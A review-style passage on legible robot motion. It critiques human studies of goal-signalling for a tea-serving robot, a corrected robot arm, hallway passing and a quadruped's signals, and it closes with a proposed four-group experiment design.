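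Recognising a robot's goal in a video is useful only if it helps people do something. Dragan (2015) tested whether it does with 18 people who filled tea orders with HERB, the two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person had to collect the ingredients that matched its colour. In the first and third of the four orders, the person had to work out from the robot's motion which of two cups it was fetching. In the second and fourth, only one cup of the pair was left, so they already knew.

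Each person worked with three kinds of motion, in an order that varied from person to person. The predictable motion was efficient, and the legible motion exaggerated the reach. The functional motion came from a standard planner that only avoids collisions and reaches the goal. Because that planner gives a different path each time, Dragan generated several and used the least legible. The functional motion is therefore a bad case, and comparing against it overstates the benefit of planning for an observer.

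The main measure was coordination time, which ran from when the robot started moving until the person named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. In the order where the cups stood close together, coordination time was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference.

Legible motion saved less time over the whole task. Total time was shorter with legible motion for 15 people, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27). The videos showed that some people inferred the right cup earlier but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. All the motions took the same amount of time, so the robot moved faster along the longer legible path. At a constant speed, the longer path would have delayed the robot's part of the work.

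Twelve people preferred the legible motion. But people also tended to rate it as more predictable than the predictable motion, and some described it as "direct" or "efficient". Some wrongly remembered the predictable arm as heading toward the other cup at first. Dragan suspects that people regard a motion as natural when it makes their job easier. In a separate test, 70% of people who had seen an example of predictable motion and didn't have to collaborate recognised it as the more predictable. Experimenters who want to measure predictability should therefore ask people who aren't relying on the robot to get a task done.

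One participant noticed that the cups came in the same order each time. He then identified the cup almost immediately during the functional motion, which was the hardest to interpret. Experimenters can prevent this by randomising the order of the goals.

People who supervise a robot also need to recognise its goal so that they can stop it when it is about to make a mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people watch an arm place coloured shapes into matching holes. The participants could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they thought it was going wrong. The arm's motion was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading, and it headed for the right place in either 75% of its 64 attempts (competent) or 25% (incompetent). Ten participants saw each of the six combinations.

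The kind of motion had no significant effect on how many of the robot's failures people missed or how often they corrected it unnecessarily. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Legible motion may also have been poorly suited to these failures. In half of them, the arm headed for a spot near the correct hole, and exaggeration can do little to distinguish two destinations that are almost the same. People in the groups with legible or predictable motion also stepped in late, when on average only 4% to 16% of the path was left, so an early signal would have made little difference.

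Wang and colleagues report that competence did matter, with people missing 11% of the incompetent robot's failures and 3% of the competent robot's. They suggest that people give an incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt. The paper's counts make this result doubtful. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 1,440 of its 1,920 attempts, and people corrected it 1,411 times. If they had missed 11% of the failures, they would have corrected it about 1,287 times, including the few unnecessary corrections. If they had missed 3%, the total would be about 1,409, almost exactly the number reported. The two rates may have been swapped, in which case people missed more of the competent robot's failures, as Wang and colleagues had predicted.

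### Passing a robot in a hallway

Someone who meets a robot in a hallway can see which end it is heading for, but needs to know which side it will pass on. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared motion that conveys the goal with motion that conveys the passing side. Forty-five people walked back and forth in a hallway 2 metres wide, placing stickers at each end, while a wheeled robot came toward them.

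Each person met five versions of the robot. One made its destination legible. Another chose a passing side at random and signalled it consistently. An adaptive version signalled the side that the person seemed less likely to take. Social Momentum, an earlier method that Mavrogiannis helped develop, reinforced whichever passing side was already emerging. The last version did nothing to make its motion legible.

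The second column of the table shows how long before their closest point the person and the robot were already on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart. The third shows the robot's share of the collision avoidance, and the last shows people's ratings of its competence from 1 to 9.

| What the robot signalled | Time before closest point (seconds) | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
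| Emerging side (Social Momentum) | 1.63 | 0.23 | 5.75 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 | 0.19 | 5.66 |
| Random side | 1.22 | 0.18 | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.14 | 5.05 |
| Goal | 0.08 | 0.09 | 4.62 |

The robot that made its goal legible did no better than the one that signalled nothing, and it did less to avoid people. A robot that emphasises its destination keeps heading straight for it, and people complained that it "took the same path I was moving". All three robots that signalled a side also let people walk with fewer abrupt changes of speed than the other two.

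Goyal and colleagues interpret a longer time before the closest point as a sign that people recognised the passing side earlier. But a robot that moves aside early lengthens that time even if the person hasn't noticed it, and the robots with the longest times also did the most avoiding. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the two adaptive robots combine signalling with making room. They added the time measure after finding no significant difference in how people rated the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". A person in a hallway could agree with that statement without knowing which side the robot would pass on.

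A second group of 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They met only the adaptive robot, Social Momentum and the robot without signals, for which the times before the closest point were 1.78, 2.35 and 0.81 seconds respectively. All the differences were significant. People also changed speed less abruptly beside Social Momentum than beside the robot without signals. Their ratings of the robots did not differ significantly, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

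Goyal and colleagues found no sign that distraction made legible motion more or less useful. But they compared the distracted people with participants from the first study instead of randomly assigning people to the two conditions. The robot also moved at only 0.33 metres per second, about a third of walking speed, which gave even distracted people time to react.

### Motion compared with lights and words

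In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of signalling a four-legged robot's next move. The 210 participants each watched ten short videos of the robot turning, setting off, passing a pedestrian or meeting one at a crossing. They chose what it would do next from six options, including "other", so guessing at random would be right about 17% of the time.

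| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| Written phrase | 88% |

The robot's path stayed the same in every version of a scenario, and only its posture and limbs changed. Cohen and colleagues didn't optimise these movements for legibility either, so the study doesn't test legible motion as a planner would produce it. The written and spoken phrases had an advantage in the test because "TURNING LEFT" is almost the same as one of the answers. Cohen and colleagues add that testing with online videos may overestimate how well explicit signals work, since a real street has noise, awkward viewing angles and people who speak other languages.

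Body movement made people more accurate than no signal did, but slightly less confident (4.2 against 4.7 out of 7). An experimenter who had asked only about confidence would have concluded that the movement did harm. Combining several signals that agreed didn't make people more accurate than the best explicit signal alone.

### A direct comparison of the two methods

None of these studies compares legible motion with selected examples. An experiment to do so would need one robot with one objective, such as the robot in the rug rooms. Every training clip would show it fetching one of two cups from a room with rugs and more than one route. Four groups of people would watch different clips:

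| Rooms | Efficient motion | Legible motion |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary behaviour | Legible motion alone |
| Chosen to reveal the objective | Selected examples alone | Both methods |

Huang's program with coverage would choose the rooms for the bottom row. The legible planner would use a small allowance, which the experimenter would first test on other people. The top left group shows how much people learn just from watching the robot.

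All four groups should watch the same number of clips, perhaps eight. If the program stops finding informative rooms before that, it can add rooms that repeat strategies it has already shown. Total viewing time should also be the same. Because legible paths are longer, it is better to hold the last frame of the shorter clips than to speed the robot up, which would make its speed a clue. The robot should fetch the left and right cups equally often and in random order.

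People take the test of the objective first because it doesn't show them what the robot does. Each person sees twelve new rooms, chooses the robot's path from four options in each, and gets no feedback. Each room contains only one cup, so even the legible planner would not exaggerate its motion, and the correct answer is the same for all four groups. The correct path should cross the rug in half of the rooms and go around it in the rest. Some rooms should offer a direct route over bare floor, to identify people who mistook a wide swing for a sign that the robot avoids the middle aisle. The experimenter reports the share of correct answers and the average regret.

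Participants next try to identify the robot's goal in new rooms with two cups. For each group, the robot moves as it did in their training clips. Every clip stops after the same number of seconds, early enough for the answer to be useful. Participants then choose "left", "right", "neither" or "can't tell yet" and rate their confidence. Stopping at the same fraction of the path instead would give viewers of the longer legible path more time.

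If the methods work as intended, legible motion will raise the goal scores and chosen rooms will raise the objective scores. Legible motion might also lower the objective scores, if people mistake the exaggerated movement for a preference. If it does, the experimenter could repeat the legible conditions with people who know that the robot swings wide to show which cup it is fetching.

Suppose a method raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 75%. If each person answered only one question, detecting this with the usual 80% probability would take about 150 people with the method and 150 without it. Because every person belongs to one row and one column of the table, 300 people in four groups of 75 would be enough to test both methods. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number. Testing whether one method weakens the other by the same 15 points would take about four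 times as many people. The experimenters should choose the main comparisons before collecting data, so that they can't pick the most flattering ones afterwards.
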